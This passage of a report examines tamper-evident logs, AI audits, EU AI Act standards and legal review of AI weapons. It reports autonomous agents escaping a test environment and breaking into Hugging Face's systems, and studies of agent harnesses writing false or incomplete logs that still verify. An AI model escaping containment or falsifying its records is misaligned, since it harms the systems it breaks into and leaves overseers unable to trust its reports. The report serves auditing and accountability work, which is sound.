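The toy function is far too weak for real use, since about one forged log in 97 would end in 75 by chance. SHA-256, which NIST has standardised, has 2²⁵⁶ possible fingerprints, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one.

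The base therefore has to send its latest fingerprint elsewhere frequently. Suppose it does so once a minute, on the minute, and an intruder takes over the logging computer at 14:07:50. The intruder can rewrite the last 50 seconds of the log, which is long enough to include a whole engagement. If the base sent a fingerprint every second, the intruder could change almost nothing recorded before the takeover. No such scheme can guarantee the truth of entries written after a takeover, as Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) acknowledge about their own design for AI agents' logs in *Agent Flight Recorder*.

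### False entries and missing ones

A valid hash chain shows that log entries have not changed since the system wrote them, but they may have been false from the start. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. The program that runs an agent usually writes the agent's log too. The researchers gave one such program a hash chain and made it write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs.

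Omissions also happen by accident. The researchers ran SWE-agent, a widely used program, as released. It refused some of the model's requests and recorded neither the requests nor the refusals. This happened in 19 of 28 runs in one set, and the records looked complete. None of the 16 agent frameworks the researchers examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

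Careful reading is a poor way to detect altered records. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records and asked readers whether anyone had altered them. Two language models spotted 49 percent of the altered records. A third model spotted 85 percent but also wrongly flagged 42 percent of the unaltered ones. People voting in groups of three spotted 37 percent of the altered records.

The researchers got much better results by keeping a separate ledger outside the agent's program and checking it and the program's record against each other. On one set of runs, with all the rules fixed in advance, this caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. These were coding tasks in a sandbox, where the ledger could capture every message to and from the model, but a complete record is harder to keep for a weapon that acts through radars, radios and guns.

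At the base, the second record could be a counter on the gun that the classifier's maker does not control. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) describes how an auditor should use such records. Before anyone looks at the records, the parties agree on the exact claim, the period it covers, which records would settle it and who writes each record. The auditor then finds the claim supported, contradicted or undecidable.

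Suppose an auditor is checking the claim that a person approved every engagement in June. The console lists 18 approvals, but the gun's counter shows 19 bursts. If the console's list is complete, one burst had no approval and the claim is false. If the console lost an hour of entries, the auditor cannot tell whether the claim is true, and should report it as undecidable and name the missing record.

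Even 19 approvals and 19 bursts would not be enough to support the claim. The auditor would also need to know that the gun cannot fire without advancing the counter, and that each approval specifies its target. Without specified targets, the operator could approve a shot at one track, the gun could fire at another, and the totals would still agree.

### Signatures, clocks and outside storage

A digital signature shows which device wrote an entry. The device signs with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If an intruder steals the secret key, forged entries will pass the same check.

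A time-stamping authority provides an independent clock. Under RFC 3161, an internet specification from 2001, the base sends the authority a fingerprint of the log, and the authority adds the time and signs the result. This can prove that the log existed by 14:08, but not that the helicopter appeared at 14:07, because that time comes from the base's own clock.

The US government's main catalogue of security controls, NIST SP 800-53, includes a control, AU-9, for protecting audit information from unauthorised modification and deletion, as *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) notes. Its optional enhancements include write-once media and storage on a physically separate system. The internet's standards body, the IETF, has published RFC 9943, which describes how an organisation can register signed statements on a log that allows only additions. It is based on *An Architecture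 for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2025). Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail* (2026) describes a format specifically for AI agents, with SHA-256 chains and optional signatures, but it is only an individual's proposal to the IETF.

Bindschaedler and colleagues compared five places to store fingerprints and found that a public blockchain is worth using when the parties have not agreed in advance on anyone they all trust. A ministry and a maker can name a trusted party in their contract, so a time-stamping authority or a shared log would probably be simpler. Storage, processing time and price are not much of an obstacle in either case. The researchers' system added 512 bytes and about 48 microseconds per event, and storing the fingerprints on a blockchain cost $2.30 per 100,000 events. The base's 70,000 or so log entries a month would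 therefore add about 36 megabytes and, with a blockchain, cost about $1.60.

### Recorders in aircraft and cars

Large airliners carry two recorders, one for flight data such as speed, altitude and control positions, and one for cockpit sound. After an accident, government investigators take charge of both, although the airline usually owns them. Under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, the sole purpose of the investigation is to prevent further accidents, and a separate process has to deal with blame. This separation makes it easier for pilots to accept a microphone in the cockpit and to speak openly after an accident.

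Even this system loses evidence. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in flight. The crew landed safely, but nobody switched off the voice recorder, and it recorded over the accident two hours later. The base overwrites its video after a week, so it needs a named person to stop the overwriting after an incident.

Cars have weaker recorders. UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that can steer and keep their speed in a motorway lane without the driver's help. The car must record when the system switches on or off, signals the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. Each entry has a timestamp accurate to within one second. These entries are usually enough to establish whether the driver or the system was in control, but they do not show what the cameras captured. A separate device, covered by UN Regulation No. 160, stores the car's speed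 and braking for a few seconds around a crash.

According to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, early driverless cars carried only simple recorders of this second kind. Companies often shared the data with investigators voluntarily, but the data showed what went wrong, not why.

| Precedent | What it records | Who owns it | Who may read it | Purpose |
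|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft recorders | At least 25 hours of flight data; two hours of cockpit sound, or 25 on newer large aircraft | Usually the airline | Accident investigators; courts under restrictions; airlines, for routine monitoring of flight data | Preventing accidents |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Changes of control, requests to take over, emergency manoeuvres, collisions | Depends on national law | Depends on national law; in Germany, authorities and people with a claim | Establishing who or what was driving |
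| UN Regulation No. 160 | Speed, braking and similar data around a crash | In the US, the car's owner or lessee | In the EU, national authorities; in the US, mostly those with the owner's consent or a court order | Accident research; in the US, also lawsuits |
| IEEE 7001 | Depends on the level | The levels do not settle this | Accident investigators, among others | Finding out how and why a system failed |

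### IEEE 7001: grades of transparency

IEEE 7001 (IEEE, 2021) is a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems in general. It grades transparency separately for five groups: users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. In *IEEE P7001*, Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) give a version for robots of the draft standard's levels for accident investigators. Each level includes the ones below it.

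| Level | What the draft requires | The base's log |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A recording that replays the situation around the system | Qualifies if someone saves the video |
| 2 | A timestamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the machine's actions | Qualifies if it includes the gun's commands |
| 3 | The same in an existing open or industry format, plus high-level decisions | Qualifies only if the maker adopts such a format |
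| 4 | The reasons for those decisions | Fails, because a score of 0.91 is not a reason |
| 5 | Tools that help investigators visualise the log | Fails, because it does not reach level 4 |

A buyer could write "level 3 for accident investigators" into a contract, and an assessor could check it. The word "compliant" alone means much less, because under the draft a system complies if it reaches level 1 for any one group. Level 1 for users is a manual that explains how the system behaves, so an air-defence gun with a good manual and no recorder could comply. Winfield and colleagues warn that saying only that a system complies would be misleading, and they want makers to report a level for each group.

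The level 4 requirement was ambitious in 2021 and still is for neural networks. Dropping it for that reason would be a mistake, because a buyer who sees a documented failure to reach level 4 at least knows that investigators may never learn why the system fired.

### First-, second- and third-party audits

A log is of little use until someone checks it. In a first-party audit, the maker's own safety department examines the maker's records. In a second-party audit, a customer such as the ministry, or someone it hires, examines them. In a third-party audit, an independent organisation such as a certification company or a government agency does.

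The maker's staff know the system best and have full access to it, but their careers depend on the maker. The ministry has its own interest in the result, particularly if its officials chose the system. A third party has the least to lose from an unfavourable finding but usually knows the system least well. Its team also needs someone who can rerun images through the classifier and someone else who knows how an air-defence crew works. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, but knowing how to audit a management system does not prepare an auditor to find a fault in a radar tracker.

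The other difficulty is that auditors may have a financial interest in what they find. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing the leading AI companies, argues that an auditor's pay should not depend on the result. It says this isn't enough, because an auditor may still fear losing future work or access after an unfavourable report. Many of the experts who could do the audits also own shares in the companies.

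The best evidence on auditor independence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. In an experiment with 473 factories, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to a random half of the factories, paid those auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The researchers made several changes at once, so the result does not show which one mattered most. A ministry could copy them all by choosing the auditor itself, paying from its own budget and having a second team repeat a sample of the checks.

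### How AI audits have gone

New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, and employers must publish a summary. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a 2024 study and found audit reports from only 18. The other 373 may not have broken the law, since some had no such tool and the law gives employers wide discretion over whether theirs is covered. But enforcement was weak. The city reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

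Investigators of a serious AI incident in 2026 had better access, but on restrictive terms. Autonomous OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked from seven questions agreed beforehand and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

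The original plan was for two days rather than six, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI invited the investigators back once to clarify how it had assembled the data and again, because their second report had noted gaps, to provide a fuller set of transcripts. METR credits OpenAI's openness with greatly improving the report. That is fair, but it also means the investigation's quality depended on the company's goodwill. If OpenAI had held to the original two days, the gaps would have remained.

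The resources an auditor needs depend on what it is checking. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied the auditors' size, the number of queries they could make and their access to a model's internal workings. More queries and larger auditors helped most in measuring whether a classifier treated two groups differently. Access to the internal workings was decisive in detecting whether a developer had secretly swapped in the model's response to a different input. These two tests used small, artificial classifiers, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to larger systems.

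Likewise, an auditor at the base who wants to estimate recall at night mainly needs more recordings of night flights, but one who suspects that the maker sent doctored results needs to run the model and look inside it. The contract should grant both kinds of access from the start, because no one can know in advance which the auditor will need.

### Annual audits in Illinois from 2028

Under an act that the governor of Illinois signed in July 2026, frontier-model developers with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that California and New York have otherwise similar laws but do not require such audits. Cooley (2026), another law firm, compares the rule to the audits that the EU's Digital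 Services Act requires of online platforms.

The engrossed bill, an earlier text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bars fees that depend on the findings. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The lead auditor must sign a report that states whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations, assesses internal controls and describes the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

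These rules are sensible and stricter than the terms of the Hugging Face investigation, but they still leave the developer with a lot of control. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the audit provisions do not require it to change auditors after a few years. It may forbid the auditor to take notes or copies, which would make it difficult to compare two long logs. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report, although the developer must keep it for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

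The bigger weakness is that the auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law and its own safety framework. Developers write these frameworks and choose their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so a developer with an undemanding framework can get a clean report. The act also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but standards for auditing the safety of frontier models are only starting to appear.

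### Destroyed and captured weapon records

In November 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian Su-24 bomber, and the two countries disagreed about whether it had entered Turkish airspace. Russia recovered the flight recorder and opened it in front of independent experts from China and Britain. The crash had destroyed 13 of the 16 memory chips, so the investigators could not read the data, and without a surviving copy the independent experts had nothing to check.

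A surviving recorder can also be dangerous if an enemy captures it. The enemy would learn from a month of the base's logs that the classifier misses many drones at night. It could also work out that operators need about 11 seconds to examine each object, and therefore how many drones to send at once.

Encrypting the records prevents an enemy who captures the recorder from reading them. The recorder needs only a public key, which can lock entries but not unlock them, and the matching secret key stays far from the base. But an enemy who also captures the classifier may be able to extract it and test drones against it, because the classifier has to be readable to run. If only the air force holds the secret key, it can refuse to unlock an embarrassing entry or claim to have lost the key, so an inspector outside the chain of command should hold a second copy.

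Giving each log entry its own key lets a base show an auditor some entries while keeping the rest secret. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, an auditor who investigates three events in a thousand gets three keys, cannot work out the others, and can confirm that the three entries are authentic. However, if the base chooses which three to unlock, it can leave out the one that matters. The auditor should choose instead, using an index of times and event types, though that index will reveal something about how the base operates.

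Remote copies protect against fire and capture, but an enemy can jam the radio link, locate the transmitter or listen in. In 2009 American officials acknowledged that Iraqi militants had intercepted unencrypted video from US Predator drones. A base that cannot risk long transmissions can send only fingerprints of its records. One 32-byte fingerprint a minute adds up to 46 kilobytes a day. If the recorder survives, the fingerprints will show whether anyone changed the entries recorded before the last fingerprint was sent. They cannot restore entries if the recorder is destroyed, and the base cannot send them during complete radio silence.

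Inspectors with security clearances can read the secret parts without publishing them. The US Air Force already runs two separate investigations after serious aircraft accidents. A safety board can promise witnesses confidentiality and keeps its privileged findings internal, while an accident board gathers its own evidence and writes a report for release. A similar arrangement would suit the base, but both boards belong to the Air Force. An inspector from outside the service would be more independent, although the government would still decide who gets a clearance and could withdraw it. The helicopter crew's families would not choose the inspector or see the secret evidence, so they would have to trust the inspector's judgment.

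The government could publish the log's last fingerprint within a day of the accident and the log itself after ten years, when the tactics are out of date. Anyone could then confirm that nobody had edited the log in the meantime. Each entry would need a long random number, because an enemy could otherwise guess short entries by trying every possible score and distance until the fingerprints matched.

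Ten years is too long for other bases that use the same classifier, and for investigators with a legal duty to examine the strike, so both need confidential access to the log much earlier. A future government may also extend the delay. The fingerprint would still be public, but without the log it would not show what happened to the helicopter.

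## European standards that carry legal effect

The EU's AI Act gives legal effect to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. A company that follows one gets a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements the standard covers. A contract can also settle what a system logs and who audits it, but it binds only the parties who sign it.

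Since 1985, EU product laws have set "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards, as the European Commission explained in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The AI Act's requirements include an appropriate level of accuracy. They apply to high-risk systems, including software that ranks emergency patients by urgency and software that searches recorded video for wanted faces.

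### From request to presumption

A standard for the face-search software would go through these steps:

1. The Commission requests standards on named subjects. It made its first AI request in 2023. CEN and CENELEC had accepted it, as the European Commission noted in the request that replaced it in 2025.
2. JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, writes a draft. Seven Commission officials observe the work, without a vote, and explain the law.
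3. National standards bodies have 12 weeks to vote on the draft and comment. This is the enquiry, and anyone can send comments through a national body.
4. The national bodies hold a formal vote on the revised text.
5. The Commission assesses the result against the Act and its own request.
6. If it is satisfied, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and the presumption begins.

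Member states and the European Parliament can still object after that. If they do, the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

The Commission assesses standards against a checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. A clause that required tests on "sufficiently varied faces" would probably fail on both points, whereas one that specified the number of faces and how to select them could pass. In February 2025, about a dozen officials tried the checklist on all the drafts and found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope and how they fit together.

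The presumption moves the burden of proof. A provider without a harmonised standard has to persuade the authority that its own accuracy test is good enough. The European Commission explains that if the provider followed a cited standard, the authority has to disprove conformity. It could do so by repeating the test and getting a worse result.

For face-search software, standards also affect who checks the product. Under Article 43 of the Act, a provider may assess its own system if it has fully applied harmonised standards, but needs an outside assessor if it has applied only some of them. A weak standard could therefore set a poor test and also let the provider skip the outside assessor who might have noticed the problem.

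A provider can use another standard or its own technical solution if it can show that its choice meets the law. The Commission can also write its own "common specifications", which bring the same presumption. In February 2026 it was not planning any, but it said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

### Ten subjects and one citation

The Commission asked for standards on ten subjects. The table combines Portail Qualité's July 2026 list with later records from national standards bodies. It gives a date for each stage because some drafts may have advanced since then.

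| Subject | Main standard | Latest listed stage |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | In development, July 2026 |
| Quality and governance of datasets | prEN 18284 | In development, July 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry, May 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development, July 2026 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development, July 2026 |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | Project without a draft text, August 2026 |
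| Robustness | prEN 18229-5 | Project without a draft text, August 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development, July 2026 |
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited in the Official Journal, October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development, July 2026 |

The standards for accuracy and robustness are the most relevant to whether a system works, and they appear to be the furthest behind. Computer vision is a partial exception because a separate draft standard for its accuracy, prEN 18281, reached the enquiry stage in March 2026.

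### Late standards and postponed duties

The Commission originally wanted the standards by 30 April 2025. JTC 21 missed that date and a later one in August. When the committee met in Copenhagen that November, the Commission was still pressing for the "long-overdue" standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to have a small group of its active experts finish the six most delayed drafts. They also allowed drafts to skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry. They hoped to have the standards ready in the last quarter of 2026, although the Act's main high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August that year.

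Experts on the committee protested. CEN-CENELEC responded to concerns about openness by saying that every draft would still go to the working groups and to public enquiry. But the working groups receive these drafts only "for information and final comments". An expert who wants the robustness standard to require tests at night would normally argue for that requirement while the group writes the text. Under the new arrangement, the expert may not see the clause until it is nearly finished, and a comment sent during the enquiry may have to wait for the next edition. The objection was reasonable, although providers facing legal duties without standards had good reason to want the standards quickly.

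Legislators then postponed the duties. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, gives late standards, late guidance and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons.

| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as face search and emergency triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

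The extra time may still not be enough. The enquiry on EN 18286 ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, and the Commission cited the standard on 14 October 2026, 349 days after the enquiry began. At the same pace, a draft would have to enter enquiry by 18 December 2026 for the Commission to cite it by 2 December 2027, and providers would have no time to apply it before the duties began.

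The new dates also exempt older designs. If a company sells its first triage system to a private hospital in November 2027, it can keep selling identical systems for years without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. This exemption is convenient for a maker with a sound product, but it also gives makers a reason to delay improvements.

Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to cars and aircraft. Its requirements will apply to them through their own sectoral laws, so a harmonised AI standard does not automatically give the maker of an automatic braking system a presumption of conformity. The 2026 regulation put industrial machinery in the same position, but until machinery has its own AI standards, its makers may rely on those cited under the AI Act.

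### EN 18286: a standard for the provider's organisation

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026. The Commission cited it through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules. The standard supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system that includes written procedures for testing before, during and after development, and for keeping records.

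CEN's enquiry draft of October 2025 shows how the committee turned this into a standard, though the final text may differ. Under the draft, the provider must write down a strategy for complying with the Act and keep its processes documented throughout the system's life. Separate clauses cover verification and validation, data management, product documentation, changes to the system, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. The draft defines quality as compliance with the Act rather than customer satisfaction.

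Under the draft, evidence for verification can come from tests, alternative calculations or a review of documents. For risks to fundamental rights, the draft also suggests testing in real-world conditions, review by independent experts and consultation with people who may be affected. These suggestions are in a note to the definition of verification, and such notes do not normally create duties.

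The draft has no normative references, so it does not make any other standard's test method compulsory. Providers can meet the Act's remaining requirements with their own technical solutions. The draft gives the example of a maker of AI fall detectors. Such a maker might have young employees fall onto a gym mat 100 times and find that the detector notices 95 of the falls. It could document the procedure, repeat it for every release and file the results. But frail people often slide slowly out of a chair, so the detector might notice only 60 in 100 real falls even though the maker's quality management is in good order.

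EN 18286 would give this maker a presumption of conformity only for the parts of the Act that the standard covers, chiefly Article 17. An authority could still find that the detector fails Article 15, which separately requires accuracy and robustness. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* overstates the standard's effect when it says that the standard "changes everything", at least for a buyer who wants to know how often a product misses a fall. A buyer can reasonably expect a conforming provider to have test records, and should ask to see them.

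The draft standard also has one clause on the maker's competence and another on its resources, although under the Commission's own checklist requirements should concern the product instead. The exception is understandable, since Article 17 regulates the provider, but it confirms that the first cited AI standard is mostly about an organisation.

### Who writes the rules

Harmonised standards affect many people who had no part in writing them. Euronews (2025) reported that Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, found that only 9 percent of JTC 21's members came from civil society. Microsoft and IBM had four members each, Google at least three and Amazon two.

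The Commission, however, told the Ombudsman that in a March 2025 questionnaire, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. Both figures could be right, since 9 percent from civil society and 45 percent from the other three groups would total 54 percent. The "independent" experts may also include consultants with industrial clients. The public cannot check the results because they are on a platform that requires a login.

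There is a good argument for a strong industry presence, since companies know how to build and test these systems and are the main users of the standards. The Commission rejected a proposal to apply the conflict-of-interest rules that govern its own expert groups, because they would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. Disclosing members' employers, however, would not exclude anyone. An engineer at a face-search company can contribute useful knowledge about error rates, and other members can judge the advice better if they know where the engineer works.

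Member counts also don't show differences in time and money. The EU gives the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) an average of €366,000 a year for its standards work on all subjects, and the consumer body ANEC €1.37 million. These groups have some influence. An organisation for small businesses convenes the working group responsible for quality and risk management, and ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness. But the groups told the Commission that long projects and the cost of taking part remain obstacles.

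### Paying to read the law

Standards bodies finance much of their work by selling standards, a practice that is hard to defend once a standard has legal effect. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction* that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law. In March 2024 it ruled in *Public.Resource.Org* that an overriding public interest justified disclosing harmonised standards that the Commission had refused to release.

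The Commission argues that the 2024 ruling does not cover drafts, minutes or agendas, because a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited in the Official Journal. On this reading, the public has been able to request access to EN 18286 since October 2026, but there is no standard it can demand to see on the other nine subjects. People can comment on drafts during the enquiry, but by then the committee has made most of its choices.

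### Standards and fundamental rights

Some critics object to the division of labour itself. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that EU law should bar the use of standards to define ethical values or fundamental rights. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wants the Commission to use common specifications to address safety and rights concerns that the standards miss. It considers JTC 21's standards oriented towards procedure and documentation, and proposes a benchmarking institute to add more substantive ones.

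Face search shows where engineers' authority over a standard might end. Suppose police search video of 50,000 people passing through a station, and the software wrongly matches one person in a thousand to a wanted face. It will flag about 50 innocent people. Engineers are the right people to specify how to measure the error rate and how many faces the test needs, but they have no special authority to decide whether finding one suspect justifies 50 wrongful matches.

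The EN 18286 draft takes from the risk-management draft a list of factors for judging how severe a risk to fundamental rights is, including how many people are affected, whether any are under 18 and whether the harm can be put right. The list is sensible, but choosing what to include is partly a political decision. Leaving these choices out of standards would not necessarily help, because each provider would then make them alone and with less scrutiny. It would be better for JTC 21 to define the measurements and for elected legislators, or the Commission under their supervision, to set the limits where rights are at stake.

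### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients, and the committee's minutes and working documents. That September, Anjinho (2025), the current Ombudsman, opened an inquiry and asked to inspect the Commission's documents.

The Commission replied that standards bodies are private organisations with their own rules, and that it did not hold the minutes or a list of affiliations. It added that it would have to withhold preparatory documents anyway, to protect the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. In an annex, CEN and CENELEC cited their rule that working documents should stay within the participating bodies. They also pointed to the public enquiry, a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. The newsletter is of limited help, however,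 because ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) states that all current projects are subject to confidentiality requirements and refers readers to their national standards body for details.

The commercial argument is plausible for draft standards, because people might use a free draft instead of buying the standard. It is much weaker for an agenda or a list of employers, which nobody would use as a substitute. The Commission's claim not to hold the documents is also unsatisfying, because several of its officials can log in to the committee's folders.

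In April 2026 the European Ombudsman asked for a meeting about what legal means the Commission had to require more openness. The Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest also requires disclosing agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision dated 25 November, found no maladministration. The Ombudsman accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviewed their work in substance and was trying to involve more of civil society. But the decision encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. The Ombudsman's *Commission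 asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced the request two days later. The Commission has no legal duty to follow the suggestions. The replies from the Commission and from CEN and CENELEC date from February, before the suggestions were made.

### A system sold to both police and army

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies whether a soldier or a private contractor operates the system. It also covers a system that has not been placed on the EU market, if its output is used in the EU only for these purposes. The Act does not affect member states' powers over national security. The 2026 regulation did not amend Article 2(3).

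How the article applies depends mostly on the word "exclusively". The results below for the face-search software follow from the article and recital 24, which explains it.

| Situation | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| A company sells the software only to the army | No |
| The company sells the same software to the police and the army | Yes, to the product and to police use; the army's own use stays outside |
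| The army buys software that the company sells only for police work | Not to the army's use |
| The army lends its military-only software to the police for a murder inquiry | Yes, to police use, and the police must ensure that it complies |
| A contractor runs the software for the army at a base | No, if the purpose is exclusively military |

A system can be within the Act's scope and still be subject to few of its requirements. If the maker of the air-defence classifier also sold it to police forces to spot drones over football matches, the exclusion would no longer cover the product. But the Act does not list spotting drones as a high-risk police use, so the requirements on accuracy, logging and documentation would probably not apply.

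### What armed forces get anyway

An army can still benefit when its supplier also sells high-risk systems to civilian customers. The maker of the face-search software needs a quality management system, test records and technical documentation for its police customers. One set of procedures for both markets is usually cheaper than two, so the army's copy may come from the same tested and documented process. The Act gives the army no right to see the documents, but the army can ask for them in its contract.

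A defence ministry can also require a supplier that sells only weapons to follow EN 18286 as a term of its contract. The supplier would then owe the ministry written test procedures and records, but no market authority would enforce this. The presumption of conformity would have no use, because the AI Act would set no requirements for the system. The ministry would have to check the supplier's work itself or pay someone to do it.

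Civilian evidence does not always apply to military use. An army can learn little from tests on faces in a well-lit station about how the software will handle faces behind smoke, or an opponent wearing a mask designed to fool it. The supplier may also split off a military version to avoid civilian duties, and after a few updates the two versions may have little in common.

If the police version causes serious harm, the Act requires the provider to report it to the civilian authority but not to warn the army, which may be running the same faulty model. The army's contract should require the supplier to give that warning and to record which components the two versions still share.

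## Who sets testing and record-keeping rules for weapons

Because the EU's AI Act leaves out systems used only for military purposes, armed forces take their testing rules mainly from the law of war and from their own defence ministries. The law of war is binding but very general. The ministries write more detailed rules, but they can rewrite or waive them.

### The duty to review a new weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires any member state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". About 175 states have joined the Protocol, including Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The United States, Israel and India have not, though the Pentagon has required similar legal reviews under its own directives since the 1970s.

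The treaty does not specify who should do the review, what evidence they need or whether they should publish the result. By most counts, only about 20 states are known to review weapons regularly. Britain has published a short account of its procedure but not its reviews.

A reviewer asks whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one bans blinding lasers, whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a military target. The last question is usually the hard one for AI, because a classifier's accuracy depends on what is in view and how it is lit, whereas a rifle is about as accurate whoever stands in front of it.

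Medical aircraft have special protection under the law of war, so a reviewer of the air-defence system needs the false-alarm rate for helicopters, not the overall rate of 1 percent. In the month when the classifier mislabelled six helicopters out of ten, the 95 percent interval for that rate ran from 26 to 88 percent. Even at the lower end, the classifier would call about one helicopter in four hostile. The reviewer might still approve the system because an operator checks each target, but the approval would depend on evidence of how often operators catch the mistake in the 33 seconds they have.

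The reviewer therefore needs separate results for each kind of protected object, a list of untested conditions, trials of the operator and machine together, and the exact software version. A lawyer working alone may not notice that ten helicopters are too few, so the review team should include someone who knows statistics.

No legal rule sets a maximum error rate. The legal review of a weapon covers its normal or expected use, and commanders separately have to take feasible precautions in each attack. A reviewer can connect the two by attaching conditions to the approval, such as limiting the weapon to daylight use. This works only if the conditions reach the commander, which they won't if they stay in a legal opinion filed at the ministry.

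Retraining a weapon's classifier raises the question of whether the weapon counts as new. In its 2006 guide to weapon reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) advised states to review modified weapons as well as new ones. That advice should cover a retrained classifier even if the gun and the radar stay the same. The first review could list the changes that require another review and require the maker to repeat the helicopter trials after every update.

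### Investigating a wrong strike

The Geneva Conventions require states to search for people suspected of the most serious violations and bring them to court. Additional Protocol I also requires commanders to suppress violations and report them. Customary law binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty, and according to the ICRC's study of it, states must investigate war crimes that their own forces may have committed.

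None of these rules mentions an event log, but an investigation of an AI weapon can hardly succeed without one. Deliberately shooting down a medical helicopter is a war crime, but doing so by honest mistake normally isn't, so investigators have to find out what the operator knew. The operator probably made a mistake if the camera view was a blur and the screen displayed "hostile drone, 91 percent". A mistake is much harder to believe if a red cross was visible for ten seconds before the operator approved the shot.

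Sometimes the error comes from outside the weapon. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, early in the 2026 war with Iran the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school that was listed as a military facility in reportedly outdated data. A missile's log would record only that the missile hit the coordinates it received. Investigators of such a strike also need to know when the target was entered in the database, on what evidence, and who last checked the entry.

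These records matter more when attacks happen faster. NOTUS also cites reports that Anthropic's Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of that war, or about one every 86 seconds. Officers cannot reconstruct a thousand decisions from memory. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

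### What Directive 3000.09 requires

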